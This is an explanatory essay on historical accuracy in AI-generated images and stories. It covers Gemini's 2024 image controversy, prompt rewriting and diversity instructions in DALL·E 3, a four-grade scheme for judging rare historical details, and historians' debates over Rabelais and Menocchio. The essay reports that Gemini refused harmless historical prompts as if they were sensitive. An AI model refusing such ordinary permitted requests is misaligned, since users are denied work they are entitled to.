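# Rare, Possible or Impossible: Historical Accuracy in AI Images and Stories of the Past

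## The Gemini images of 2024 and how a request becomes a picture

Historical accuracy in generative AI is how well AI-generated pictures and stories of the past agree with what historians know about it. The problem arises because requests are short. Someone who types "a market in medieval London" gives only a place and a rough date, so the system must choose the age, sex, skin colour and clothes of each person it shows. It can invent people who were never there or leave out people who were there in small numbers.

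Inventing people became a public scandal in February 2024. On February 1, Google added image creation to its chatbot Bard, and a week later it renamed the chatbot Gemini, according to Google's *Release Notes*. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a Google model that turns text into images. Within three weeks users were posting the results on X. A former Google employee complained that it was "embarrassingly hard" to make the chatbot admit there were any white people. Other users requested historical figures. Quartz described a request for a pope that produced a woman and a Black man, and a request for a "historically accurate" medieval British king that produced several races and a woman ruler. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported similar complaints about pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

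Some of these images are better attested than others. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts produced the pictures of a founding father and of Nazi-era soldiers, but reporters reproduced part of the pattern. *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson's article for The Verge, describes a colleague who asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got what appeared to be Black and Native American women, among others, but a request for "the Founding Fathers" returned almost all white men. This last result doesn't disprove the users' posts, because image generators work partly by chance and Google may already have been changing the product. However, nobody can tell from the screenshots how often Gemini made such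 pictures.

Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" on 21 February and stopped Gemini from making images of people the next day. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable", as Fortune (2024) reported.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the fullest explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The other cause was that the model had grown more cautious over time and begun to refuse harmless prompts as if they were sensitive. Robertson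 had run into such refusals. On a desktop computer, Gemini would produce neither German soldiers of the Nazi period nor "an American president from the 1800s", and it turned down one reporter's request for Vikings while granting Robertson's. Some of these refusals may have been a temporary measure, since Robertson was testing on the day Google promised a fix.

Google had said that an improved version would come "soon", and announced it six months later, on 28 August 2024, in *New in Gemini*. The company promised that Gemini would again generate images of people with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers and only in English. It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. The release notes list the feature for subscribers on 9 October. Free users began to get it in late February 2025, as 9to5Google reported in *Imagen 3 people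 generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, and by that December Google (2025) had opened image generation to school accounts for all ages. In the August announcement, Google mentioned better evaluation sets and "clear product principles" but did not explain how Gemini would now treat a request about the past.

### From typed request to finished picture

Raghavan wrote of "tuning" without saying where in the system it acted. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the product's risks and the measures against them, had already described a rival image generator in more detail. When someone uses DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT, the request goes to GPT-4, a language model, rather than straight to the image model. Software checks the request using blocklists and classifiers, small models trained to spot forbidden content, and GPT-4 may refuse it. If the request passes, GPT-4 writes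 a new, longer description and sends that to the image model.

This hidden step is called prompt rewriting. The programmer Simon Willison typed a request for "a super posh pelican with a monocle" watching the Monaco Formula 1 race, and ChatGPT turned it into four separate prompts for four pictures. One prompt perched the pelican on a railing and made the monocle gold, details Willison hadn't asked for. OpenAI wanted such additions because a vague request tends to produce a dull image.

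Rewriting also enforces rules by removing the names of public figures, making branded objects generic, and adding specific attributes to people the user left undescribed. In one of OpenAI's examples, a prompt for Nelson Mandela in a superhero's suit became a prompt for "a well-respected elderly black politician". Losing the name is a serious problem for a picture of the past, because the name specified who the man was.

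Some evidence suggests that rewriting users' prompts does them more harm than good. The Decoder, a news site, reported that automatic rewriting removed nearly 58 percent of DALL·E 3's advantage over the older DALL·E 2 in an online experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,891 participants. The likely reason is that the added details may not serve the user's purpose. This applies to historical images too, although the experiment was not about history.

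The rewriter is a language model, and it expands a prompt the same way a chatbot writes a historical story. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose a story opens with "In the summer of 1805 the ship's surgeon put down". The next word may well be "his", because that word often follows in texts about naval surgeons. The surgeon is then a man, and the model computes the rest of the story with that word as part of the text. None of these steps requires checking a historical record, such as the ship's muster roll. Current chatbots can search the web or reason at length before they answer, which can bring in evidence. Without such help, the scene depends on which words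 usually follow others in the training text, which includes novels as well as scholarship.

A story can include a sailor without mentioning his skin colour, but a colour picture of his face has to show it.

DALL·E 3 makes its pictures by diffusion. To train a diffusion model, engineers take a very large number of images with captions and add random noise to them, a little or a lot, up to the point where only static remains. The model learns to estimate the noise in a spoiled image, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static. The model estimates the noise, the software removes some of it, and the two repeat this many times, with the prompt steering each step, until an image stands where the static was. (Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece instead, much as a language model builds a sentence.)

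Each patch of static gives a different picture, so a hundred requests for a doctor produce a hundred different doctors. The share of them who are women, or white, depends on the model. When discussing DALL·E 2, OpenAI explained that generative models try to match the distribution of their training data, including its biases. So when a prompt leaves a detail open, the training images largely determine what the model shows by default.

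Words describing one person in a prompt can also change other parts of the image. OpenAI tested a concert scene with a woman playing the violin and a man playing the guitar, leaving the woman's race unspecified. She tended to look Asian when the prompt described the man as Asian, but not when it described him as African. In another pair of images, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in mid-century clothes reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the blurred park behind him. A rewriter that adds an ancestry to one figure in a historical scene may therefore also change where the scene appears to be set.

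After the image model finishes, more classifiers check the picture and can block it. OpenAI tested the whole chain on 500 prompts that had often produced public figures in an early trial. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of the prompts, and the image component stopped another 29.0 percent. About 0.7 percent still produced a picture of a public figure.

### The diversity instruction

Developers who dislike a model's defaults can retrain it, which is slow and expensive, or change the prompt before it reaches the model. One such change is a diversity instruction, which is wording added to the prompt so that the people in the pictures vary in race or sex.

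The defaults were real. Robertson cited a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour every time. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, generated twenty images of "a successful person" with DALL·E and got a less varied set than they thought a fair system would produce. Diversity in these images is harder to measure than it looks. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues pointed out in *Stable Bias* that the usual definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people, and the people in these images do not exist.

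Not every model leaned towards men. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI had a partial explanation for how the number of women can change. Its filters for sexual content had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and when OpenAI loosened the filters for DALL·E 3, the bias against generating women shrank. A model's defaults can therefore come from a decision about sexual content that was unrelated to who holds which job.

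OpenAI introduced its first diversity step in July 2022, for DALL·E 2. It applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in OpenAI's example, "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users in its internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the system added words such as "African" or "Asian" to the user's prompt.

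With DALL·E 3, the instruction moved into the text that tells ChatGPT how to rewrite prompts. Users obtained that text by asking for it, and The Decoder judged it genuine because different accounts received the same wording. One rule, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, called for specifying each person's descent and gender in all images with people. The choices were to be "grounded in reality", and The Decoder printed the example that followed: "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race". That example is sound for nurses or judges today, but it contradicts the "grounded in reality" principle when applied to periods when law or custom closed an occupation to all but one group.

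OpenAI acknowledged the side effects. Given a prompt about tiny potato kings in a potato palace, the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the potato citizens. A user described a more ordinary case on OpenAI's developer forum, in a post titled *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*. The user was making pictures of childhood memories and had asked for a farm in the early 1990s, with a boy, his parents and his brother watching water burst through a road. The user complained that the rewriter had added Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian and Black people, treating the ancestry of real people the user remembered as a detail to be filled in.

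OpenAI scored several versions of its prompt rewriting on how closely the resulting prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are useful only for comparing versions. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the improved ones 64.0. A second rewriting pass, by a model trained for the job, would have raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the extra pass made the system slower and more complex. It also acknowledged that its chosen mix of people might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

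Gemini probably worked in the same way, though this is an inference. The word "diverse" appeared in its introduction to Robertson's senators, and the phrase "striving for historical accuracy and inclusivity" appeared in its reply to the user who wanted a medieval king, which suggests that similar wording had been added somewhere between the request and the picture. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team and whom Google later fired, wrote in Time that Gemini probably had a component for showing darker skin tones. Mitchell thought the aim was reasonable but the design was crude, because it treated every request the same way without checking whether the user wanted a historical picture or a varied one.

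Such a step would have to do more than detect that a request is about the past. Raghavan did not say how a person or a program should recognise the cases without a range. George Washington is an easy case, but a crowd, a regiment or a profession is much harder. Critics of Gemini mostly ignored this difference and listed the popes, soldiers and senators together as absurdities. A picture of a woman as a senator in the 1800s is wrong, since the first woman senator served in 1922, but a few Black men did serve in the Senate after the Civil War. Some of the pictures that people condemned together in February 2024 therefore showed things that never happened, while others showed things that may only have been rare.

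## Typical, rare, unrecorded and impossible

Four grades are enough to tell such pictures apart. Each depends on how common a feature was in the group shown and on what evidence of it survives. The group is the reference class, for instance the trumpeters of the English king in 1509. The share of its members who have the feature is the base rate:

P(feature | place, time, role)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". If the English court had nine royal trumpeters in 1509 and one was Black, then P(Black | English court, 1509, royal trumpeter) is 1/9, or about 11 percent.

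| Grade | Base rate | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | More than half | Good knowledge of the group as a whole |
| Rare but real | Low, but above zero | At least one supported case |
| Possible but unrecorded | Unknown | No known case, and no known fact against it |
| Impossible | Zero, if what is known is right | A known fact contradicts it |

A feature that a third of a group shares is neither typical nor rare, so it can be called "common." A harder problem is that historians can seldom count a whole group and often have only one case. Even if only one member of a group of N people is known to have had the feature, the base rate is at least 1/N. An unrecorded feature has no such minimum, but it could still have been widespread if nobody thought it worth writing down.

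A Black trumpeter at the Tudor court was rare but real, at least between late 1507 and early 1512. In April 1509 royal clerks listed nine trumpeters by name because each was to receive black cloth for the funeral of Henry VII, and one of them was John Blanke. According to The National Archives' *Investigating a life*, he first appears in the accounts in November 1507 as "John Blanke the blacke Trumpet", earning eight pence a day, and an artist painted him twice in the roll of a tournament held in 1511. Historic Royal Palaces' *John Blanke* notes that he is the only Black Tudor with a surviving identifiable image.

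Other details of the scene fall into other grades. White trumpeters are typical. A woman passing as a man among them is possible but unrecorded. Blanke with a valved trumpet is impossible, because instrument makers added valves only in the 1810s. Nothing is known of Blanke's childhood, so a story could set it in Granada without contradicting the record. Catalina de Motril, an African woman in the retinue that Katherine of Aragon brought to England in 1501, came from there.

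### What makes a depiction impossible

The clearest impossibilities concern named people. A picture of George Washington as a Black man contradicts what is known about him, and so does a picture of John Blanke as a white man. The same certainty applies to a group when every member is known. Historians know who each of the fifty-six signers of the Declaration of Independence was, so a picture of a Black signer contradicts the record even when the prompt names nobody. A picture of a Black attendant in Philadelphia at that time does not, because Robert Hemings, an enslaved Black teenager, attended Thomas Jefferson there while Jefferson was drafting the Declaration.

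Other things are impossible because they came after the period shown. A stall selling potatoes in a medieval London market is an anachronism, because potatoes come from South America and Europeans first encountered them in the sixteenth century. The certainty of such a judgement depends on how well historians know the date. They can date inventions confidently from patents and catalogues, but they may later find that a first contact between peoples happened earlier than they could previously prove. The evidence for Europeans in North America around the year 1000 was mostly Icelandic sagas until archaeologists excavated a Norse settlement in Newfoundland in the 1960s.

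A rule against something is much weaker evidence that it never happened. A law barring women from an army shows what the lawmakers wanted, but it is poor evidence of who served. Hannah Snell served in the British marines in the 1740s as James Gray, and Deborah Sampson joined the Continental Army in 1782 as Robert Shurtliff. Both later drew military pensions. The known cases are a minimum, because a woman who evaded such a ban and passed as a man all her life appears in the muster rolls as a man.

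Some exceptions to a rule needed no disguise. For about two hundred years, Roman soldiers could not legally marry while serving, but they had families anyway. North East Museums' *Africans on Hadrian's Wall* suggests that their unofficial children may have joined the father's unit to gain citizenship. Those who made a rule could also suspend it, even one that seemed absolute. *Living Propaganda and Self-Serving Recruitment* (Kehoe and Greenhalgh, 2017) reports that Hitler set aside the Nazi army's racial rules in 1941 to form a German-Arab training unit.

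A woman in the US Senate of the 1800s is nevertheless impossible, because the complete list of senators includes no women from that period. The list would be enough proof even if no rule or custom had kept women out.

### Grading the Gemini pictures

The request for a German soldier from 1943 had produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. The white man is typical. There is plenty of evidence that men of colour also wore German uniform, including those in the Indian Legion. The Germans recruited the legion from Indian prisoners of war who had fought for Britain in North Africa, and it had about 3,500 men by the beginning of 1943, the historian Baijayanti Roy writes in *The Indian Legion of the German Armed Forces*, published in The Wire.

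The Arab units, known together as the Free Arabian Legion, began with about 30 volunteers in 1941. General Felmy, who was in charge of them, recalled after the war that they got German uniforms and "Free Arabia" arm bands once a new commander took over in January 1942 (Felmy and Warlimont, *German Exploitation of Arab Nationalist Movements in World War II*). One unit, formed in August 1942, had 263 Arabs from Iraq, Syria, Palestine and French North Africa. *The Free Arabian Legion*, a popular article, describes the legion as a largely volunteer force of Black and Muslim soldiers.

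So a Black soldier like the one in Gemini's picture is rare but real, if the picture shows him serving as such a man would have. Indian legionaries wore a leaping tiger on the right arm. They served in their own unit under a German commander, and German soldiers had insulting names for them. Stefan Petke, a historian in Berlin, told Ynet that the Arab units failed in the fighting in Tunisia in 1943, and that the Germans then disarmed them and used them as labourers. There is much less evidence for a Black rifleman whose white comrades treat him as an equal than for a Black man in the same uniform carrying a shovel.

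The Asian woman is harder to defend. Men from Central Asia served in the Turkestan Legion, which the Germans formed in 1942 from Soviet prisoners, and many German women worked for the armed forces as clerks and telephonists. But there seems to be no record of an Asian woman serving as a German soldier, so she is at best possible but unrecorded.

Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, both of Mississippi, entered the US Senate in the 1870s, so a Black senator from that decade is rare but real. The medieval kings of England were few and their parents are known, so a Black king of England in that period is impossible. The same set of pictures includes a woman ruler, and whether she is possible depends on whether "king" means the title or anyone who ruled. No woman held the title, but Æthelflæd ruled Mercia, in the English Midlands, in the early tenth century.

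When asked for a picture of a pope, Gemini produced a woman and a Black man. No woman is on the list of popes, and the story of Pope Joan is a legend that first appears in the thirteenth century. But the *Liber Pontificalis*, an early collection of papal biographies, describes three popes as African: Victor I in the second century, Miltiades in the fourth and Gelasius I in the fifth. This doesn't establish their skin colour, because Phoenician, Italian, Berber and African populations had mixed in Roman North Africa for centuries, as Walton, Marsh and colleagues explain in *Beachy Head Woman*, a 2025 study of a skeleton from Roman Britain. A Black pope in the early Church is therefore possible but unrecorded. A Black pope in the Renaissance is impossible, because portraits and biographies of the popes of that period survive.

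### How the choice of group changes the grade

The base rate depends on which group one counts. The men of the Indian Legion were a tiny fraction of the roughly nine million people Germany had under arms in 1943, and of the two and a half million Indians who served on the British side during the war. They were a far larger share of Indian prisoners. MIDA's *The making of a cosmopolitan jangi qaidi*, from a research project on India in German archives, cites British figures of 12,000 Indian prisoners in German camps, of whom at most 3,200 trained with the legion.

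| Reference class | Share who were Indians in German uniform |
|---|---|
| Everyone under arms for Germany in 1943 | About 1 in 2,600 |
| Indian soldiers of the Second World War | About 1 in 700 |
| Indian prisoners of war in German camps | About 1 in 4 |
| Rank and file of the Indian Legion | Nearly all |

All four rows describe the same men. Every person belongs to many groups, and arithmetic can't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It means that anyone can make a picture look normal by narrowing the group, or absurd by widening it. For a picture or story, the sensible group is the one the request describes. "A German soldier in 1943" matches the first row. "Troops guarding the French coast near Bordeaux in late 1943" describes a much smaller group with a much larger share of Indians, because the legion patrolled about 60 kilometres of that coast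 from September.

The order of the terms matters too, as a Viking grave shows. In 1878 the antiquarian Hjalmar Stolpe excavated grave Bj 581 at Birka, a trading town on a Swedish island. It held a sword, an axe, a fighting knife, two lances, two shields, 25 armour-piercing arrows and two horses. Archaeologists long assumed the dead person was a man. A later study of the bones classified the skeleton as female. This was controversial, so Hedenstierna-Jonson, Kjellström and colleagues tested the DNA and confirmed that the person was female in *A female Viking warrior confirmed by genomics* (2017).

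*Viking warrior women?* (Price, Hedenstierna-Jonson and colleagues, 2019) reports that archaeologists have excavated more than 1,100 graves at Birka, of which only 75 contain any offensive weapon and only two contain a full set. At least one of the 75 is a woman's, as is one of the two with a full set. But if about half of the 1,100 graves are women's, only about one woman in 550 is known to have had a full set. A picture of an ordinary woman at Birka should therefore not give her a sword, though a picture of that particular grave should show a woman.

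These shares are unreliable because two graves are too few to support a percentage. Archaeologists have also sexed many Viking graves only by the objects in them, treating weapons as a sign of a man, so other armed women may be among the 75.

The feature also needs a definition. DNA proves that the person in Bj 581 was female. That she was a warrior is an inference, because mourners sometimes put weapons into the graves of people who never used them, including small children. Price and colleagues still think she lived as a professional warrior, citing the lack of household tools, the nearby graves with weapons and the grave's position outside the gate of a fortress, next to a hall full of arms. They also ask why nobody doubted that the person was a warrior while archaeologists believed the skeleton was a man's. This is a fair criticism of the critics but weaker evidence about her, since earlier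 scholars may have been too quick to identify a supposedly male skeleton as a warrior's. If the feature is "a woman buried with a warrior's equipment", it is rare but real. The same woman most likely fought in battle too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Several rare details in one scene

Rare details become far rarer in combination. If two features are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other, the chance of both is the product of the two:

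P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If three independent details are each true of one person in a hundred, all three are true of one person in a million. Combining details can therefore move a description from rare to unrecorded, even when each detail is documented. There was a Black trumpeter at the Tudor court, and some women passed as men in later armies, but there is no record of a Black woman passing as a man among the king's trumpeters.

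The same arithmetic applies to groups. Suppose, generously, that one German soldier in a thousand looked like Gemini's Black man and another one in a thousand like its Asian woman. About six in every million random groups of three soldiers would then include one of each and a typical soldier. Each figure may be defensible on its own, but sets that regularly come out like this do not resemble the German army.

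Large crowds are more likely than small groups to include someone with a rare feature. If one person in a hundred has the feature, a crowd of 50 includes at least one such person about 39 percent of the time and two or more about 9 percent of the time. In a crowd of 500, the chance that nobody has it is less than 1 percent. A painter who fills a huge medieval market with only typical people has therefore also painted an improbable scene.

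Real details are often not independent, in which case P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance of B given A. An Indian in German uniform was unusual in 1943, but the Germans kept the Indians together in one legion, so the man next to him was probably Indian too. Ten of them on a French beach are therefore likelier than one Indian among nine Germans. The religions in the picture are also likely to appear together, because Subhas Chandra Bose, the Indian nationalist who helped to found the legion, insisted on mixing Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs within its units. The British had organised their Indian units by religion, region or ethnicity.

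None of this counts against a documented case. In January 1512 Henry VIII gave John Blanke wedding clothes that cost £9, including violet cloth with fur, a black doublet and scarlet hose. Blanke had also successfully petitioned the king for higher wages. Anyone who multiplied the odds of a Black musician, a royal wedding present and a successful pay claim would conclude that no such man existed, but the same method would rule out any real person described in enough detail. A low base rate is a good reason not to make up such a man at random, but it is no reason to doubt a wage book and a signed warrant.

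### When missing evidence counts

Many arguments about rare people turn on what the records lack. Absence of evidence means that nobody has found a trace. It becomes evidence of absence only if a trace would probably have survived and someone would have found it. The number that matters is

P(no trace | it happened)

If this value is close to zero, a missing trace is strong evidence that the thing did not happen. The evidence weakens as the value rises and is negligible when it is close to one.

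In January and February 1513 the clerks named all 16 royal trumpeters, and Blanke is not among them, so he had almost certainly stopped serving as one. The lists are much weaker evidence about the other trumpeters' colour, because clerks could name a Black man without mentioning that he was Black. Blanke appears in the 1509 funeral list simply as "John Blank", and we know he was Black only from the earlier wage entries and the painting.

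Hadrian's Wall, the Roman frontier in northern Britain, shows that a missing trace can be weak evidence of absence. North East Museums estimates a garrison of some 15,000 soldiers and assumes as many civilians, servants and slaves, over a period of 300 years. Archaeologists have recovered only about 100 tombstones. If one set of inhabitants replaced another every thirty years, about 300,000 people lived there in total, and one in 3,000 has a surviving tombstone. If 1,000 of them were Africans, and they were as likely as anyone else to have a surviving tombstone, the chance that no African tombstone would survive is (1 − 1/3,000) to the power of 1,000, or about 72 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there had been 1,000 Africans or none should, on finding no African tombstones, lower the probability of 1,000 only from 50 to about 42 percent.

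In fact, two of the 100 stones commemorate Africans: Victor, a former slave from north-west Africa, and Gaius Cossutius Saturninus, a legionary from Hippo Regius in what is now Algeria. Africans were therefore present on the Wall, but rare. With so small a sample, their true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent, and even that range assumes that every group was equally likely to put up tombstones, which is doubtful.

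A unit of North African soldiers also served at the fort of Aballava, now Burgh by Sands in Cumbria. According to Epigraphic Database Heidelberg's *Votive inscription from Aballava*, its commander, Vibianus, set up an altar there between 253 and 255. He dedicated it to Jupiter, the divinities of the two emperors and the guardian spirit of "the unit of Aurelian Moors", as EAGLE's *RIB 2042* translates the inscription. The unit may have had about 500 men, according to BlackPast.

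A North African soldier might even be typical at Aballava, but the altar cannot prove it. The unit's name suggests that the army raised it in the reign of Marcus Aurelius, which ended more than seventy years before Vibianus set up his stone, and by then local men may have filled the ranks. This happened in the *Ala Afrorum*, a cavalry unit named after Africans. Karwansaray Publishers' *The Ala Afrorum* finds only one probable trooper in the unit's inscriptions at Cologne who was clearly African, Hanno, son of Himilco. The other known members were mostly Germanic. Anyone drawing Aballava would also have to guess the soldiers' skin colour, because the altar doesn't indicate it and "Moor" covered people from a region where it varied.

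### Cases that changed grade

A grade describes the evidence at a given date, and new evidence can move it either way. Between 1983 and 1985, archaeologists excavated a tenth-century cemetery at Sárrétudvari in eastern Hungary, with 262 graves, 58 of them containing weapons. Grave 63 held a silver hair ring, a string of beads, an arrowhead, pieces of a quiver and part of a bow. Tihanyi, Maár and colleagues (2024), in *‘But no living man am I’*, examined the bones and DNA and concluded that the dead person was a woman. She is the first woman known to have been buried with weapons in the tenth-century Carpathian Basin. Before this study, such a burial was possible but unrecorded, although the bones had been excavated almost forty years earlier. Tihanyi and colleagues do not conclude that she was a warrior. Changes in her bones may have come from regular physical activity, but age and illness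 can leave similar marks.

Interpretations of the Beachy Head Woman changed in the opposite direction. In 2012, staff on a local history project found her skeleton in a box in the basement of Eastbourne Town Hall, on the south coast of England. The only record with it was a label reading "Beachy Head (1959)". Radiocarbon dating placed her between AD 129 and 311. In 2013, researchers at the University of Dundee judged that the shape of her skull was consistent with sub-Saharan African ancestry, but warned that such judgements are difficult because skulls vary so much within populations. Newspapers, history books and school materials left out the warning and presented her as one of the first Black Britons.

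In 2017, an early DNA analysis suggested that she came from the eastern Mediterranean instead, perhaps Cyprus. The researchers had too little data to publish, but the press reported the finding. Walton and colleagues then used a newer method to recover far more of her DNA and compared it with DNA from other people of the period, including 96 from rural Roman Britain. She was genetically similar to the local population, and they found no sign of recent sub-Saharan ancestry.

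Selina Brace, the geneticist who led the new work on Beachy Head Woman, said of the result that "it just alters her story", according to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on England’s Beachy Head Woman*. A portrait of Beachy Head Woman as an African contradicts what is known, so it is impossible. A woman of sub-Saharan descent on the Sussex coast in Roman times is again possible but unrecorded, because the case that supported it no longer does. An African somewhere in Roman Britain remains rare but real, because the tombstones of Victor and Saturninus are separate evidence.

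Her portrait also had to change. The 2013 team modelled the face from the bones but had to choose the colours, and they picked brown eyes, dark curls and a mid-tone skin that would suit many populations. In 2025 Walton and colleagues scanned that model, kept the shape of the face and recoloured it using the DNA, which gave a 91 percent likelihood of blue eyes, 96 percent for light hair and 71 percent for skin between pale and dark.

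## How historians judge what could have happened

DNA can correct the eye colour in a dead woman's portrait, but it can't show what she believed or why she acted as she did. Stories consist largely of beliefs and motives, and even a picture of a man at prayer involves a guess about what he is thinking. Historians have disagreed for decades about how far such guesses may go. The most relevant disputes here concern the religion of a French novelist, the marriage of a peasant woman and the deaths of two girls on a slave ship.

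### Could Rabelais have been an unbeliever?

François Rabelais, a doctor and former friar, published the comic novel *Pantagruel* in 1532. In 1922 the scholar Abel Lefranc argued in his introduction to a new edition that its jokes concealed an attack on Christianity. Lucien Febvre, a co-founder of the French historical journal *Annales*, answered in 1942 with *The Problem of Unbelief in the Sixteenth Century*. About half of the book deals with Lefranc's reading. The rest argues more broadly that people in Rabelais's time lacked the means to become unbelievers in any serious sense. Febvre wrote that supposing otherwise was an anachronism like giving the Greek philosopher Diogenes an umbrella.

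Febvre reasoned as follows:

1. Historians should ask whether Rabelais could have rejected Christianity, rather than whether he did. They can't see into his head, but they can reconstruct the conditions in which he lived.
2. In those conditions, Christianity shaped the whole of life. Parents had a newborn baptised without delay, the Church regulated what people ate, and an outbreak of plague meant pilgrimages and vows to Saint Sebastian. To refuse a Christian burial was unthinkable.
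3. To break with something so pervasive, a person needs support from outside it, which Febvre called a lever. Neither the philosophy nor the science of the time offered one. Febvre wrote of "mental tools" (*outillage mental*) and thought that even the language was short of them, since French had no words yet for "absolute", "relative" or "causality".
4. A few hot-heads may have denied Christianity all the same. But without solid reasons this was only a private whim, and it deserves no more discussion than the sneers of a tavern drunkard who hears that the earth is moving.
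5. Rabelais was therefore either a Christian or an unbeliever of a kind that historians can ignore.

*The Concept of Anachronism and the Historian's Truth*, by the French philosopher Jacques Rancière (2015; first published in 1996), examines the role of the drunkard in this argument. One well-documented unbeliever would refute Febvre's claim if it made no exception for the drunkard. The exception lets a historian dismiss any unbeliever as another hot-head, so no discovery can refute the claim. It then becomes a claim about who deserves a historian's attention rather than about what people could think.

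The missing lever is easier to check, and several candidates existed. D. P. Walker, who reviewed the English translation for The New York Review of Books in 1983, pointed to the Roman poet Lucretius, who explained the world by atoms. Another was Celsus, an ancient critic of Christianity whose arguments survived because the Church Father Origen quoted them to refute them. In a second study in 1942, Febvre used Celsus to explain how the anonymous *Cymbalum Mundi* could have been radically anti-Christian in 1537, only five years after *Pantagruel*. But Walker also noted that Renaissance readers knew the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and used him to defend Christianity, so an available argument doesn't always become a lever.

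In *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg used Inquisition trial records to study a man who broke with the Church with hardly any philosophy. Domenico Scandella, known as Menocchio, was a miller in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy. The Inquisition tried him in 1584 and again in 1599, and the second trial led to his execution. Menocchio told the inquisitors that earth, air, water and fire had once been mixed together, that a mass had formed in them as cheese forms in milk, and that the angels were worms that had appeared in it. He denied that Mary was a virgin and that Christ was God, and he regarded the sacraments as merchandise. He had read about a dozen books, including travel tales and a popular retelling of the Bible, and had taken from them ideas that their authors never put there.

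Menocchio's case weakens Febvre's argument but doesn't quite refute its conclusion. He was tried half a century after *Pantagruel*, in another country, and he talked about God constantly, so he wasn't an atheist in the modern sense. But he rejected much of what made someone a Christian, and he did so without a scientific revolution or a word for "causality". Ginzburg also complained that Febvre had studied a small educated group and then written about "the men of the sixteenth century", most of whom were peasants. Ginzburg preferred to think of a culture as a flexible cage, which limits people but leaves them some freedom.

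In a book on the Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi, the historian David Wootton argued that Sarpi's private notebooks contain the thoughts of an unbeliever. He then argued against Febvre, in the *Journal of Modern History* in 1988, that unbelief was a real option in early modern Europe. If it was, most unbelievers had a strong reason to keep quiet, because the authorities burned people for lesser offences. In the terms of the previous section, P(no trace | it happened) was high, so a shortage of written unbelief is weak evidence that nobody disbelieved. Some later scholars have changed the question accordingly. A *General Introduction* to research on acceptable opinion in the sixteenth century follows the historian Jean-Pierre Cavaillé in examining what people could not say, without claiming that there were things they could not think.

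Rancière made the more basic objection that Febvre had assumed what he needed to prove, namely that people belong wholly to their time. If living in 1532 means sharing the beliefs of 1532, then Rabelais believed simply because he was alive. Rancière traced part of the argument's effect to Febvre's style. Febvre wrote in the present tense: "A child is born. He lives. Without delay, they take him to the church". Many children did not live, so the second sentence means "if he lives". Without the "if", a description of what usually happened reads as though nothing else could have happened. Writers who know a period well are especially prone to this mistake, because they know so many details of the typical life.

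Rancière argued that history happens because some people do not resemble their time. His example was the nineteenth-century French workers he had studied, who spent their nights reading and writing when they were supposed to be resting for the next day's labour. He also thought it dangerous to argue from impossibility, because Holocaust deniers do the same when they declare that a documented event could not have taken place. He proposed distinguishing three claims. The claim that Diogenes had an umbrella is a plain error, because historians know what Athenians carried. The claim that Rabelais was an unbeliever is a hypothesis that historians should regard with great suspicion, given what they know about him and about belief in his day. They have no right to make the third claim, that he *could not* have been one.

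Rancière's further claim that "there is no anachronism" is too strong, because some ideas depend on a discovery and can be dated as firmly as an object like an umbrella. A character in a story set in 1532 may doubt that God made the animals, but he can't argue from natural selection. Walker thought historians would always be at risk of reading later opinions into earlier minds, and this part of Febvre's warning still stands despite the criticism of his work.

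The less obvious risk is that a familiar word had another meaning. Alec Ryrie (2018) explains that medieval and early modern people understood reason as a power of perception, whereas people since the eighteenth century have mostly thought of it as a method for solving problems. Christians could also take pride in believing what seemed absurd. Tertullian, an early Church Father, said he believed in Christ's incarnation because it seemed absurd. A modern novelist who finds a sixteenth-century man calling a doctrine contrary to reason may therefore mistake a boast of faith for secret doubt. "Atheism" is just as easy to misread. According to Hoffmann (2010), early modern writers used the word while they were working out a new idea of belief, as something a person has to choose and keep up against doubt. Someone whose neighbours called him an atheist might therefore have been very different from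 a modern atheist.

So a sceptical miller in a story set in the sixteenth century is no mistake. He becomes one if he talks like Voltaire.

### What did Bertrande know?

Febvre asked whether something could have happened at all. More often, historians know that something happened but not why, and have to fill the gap. The best-known dispute about how to fill it concerns Bertrande de Rols, a peasant from Artigat, a village in the foothills of the Pyrenees.

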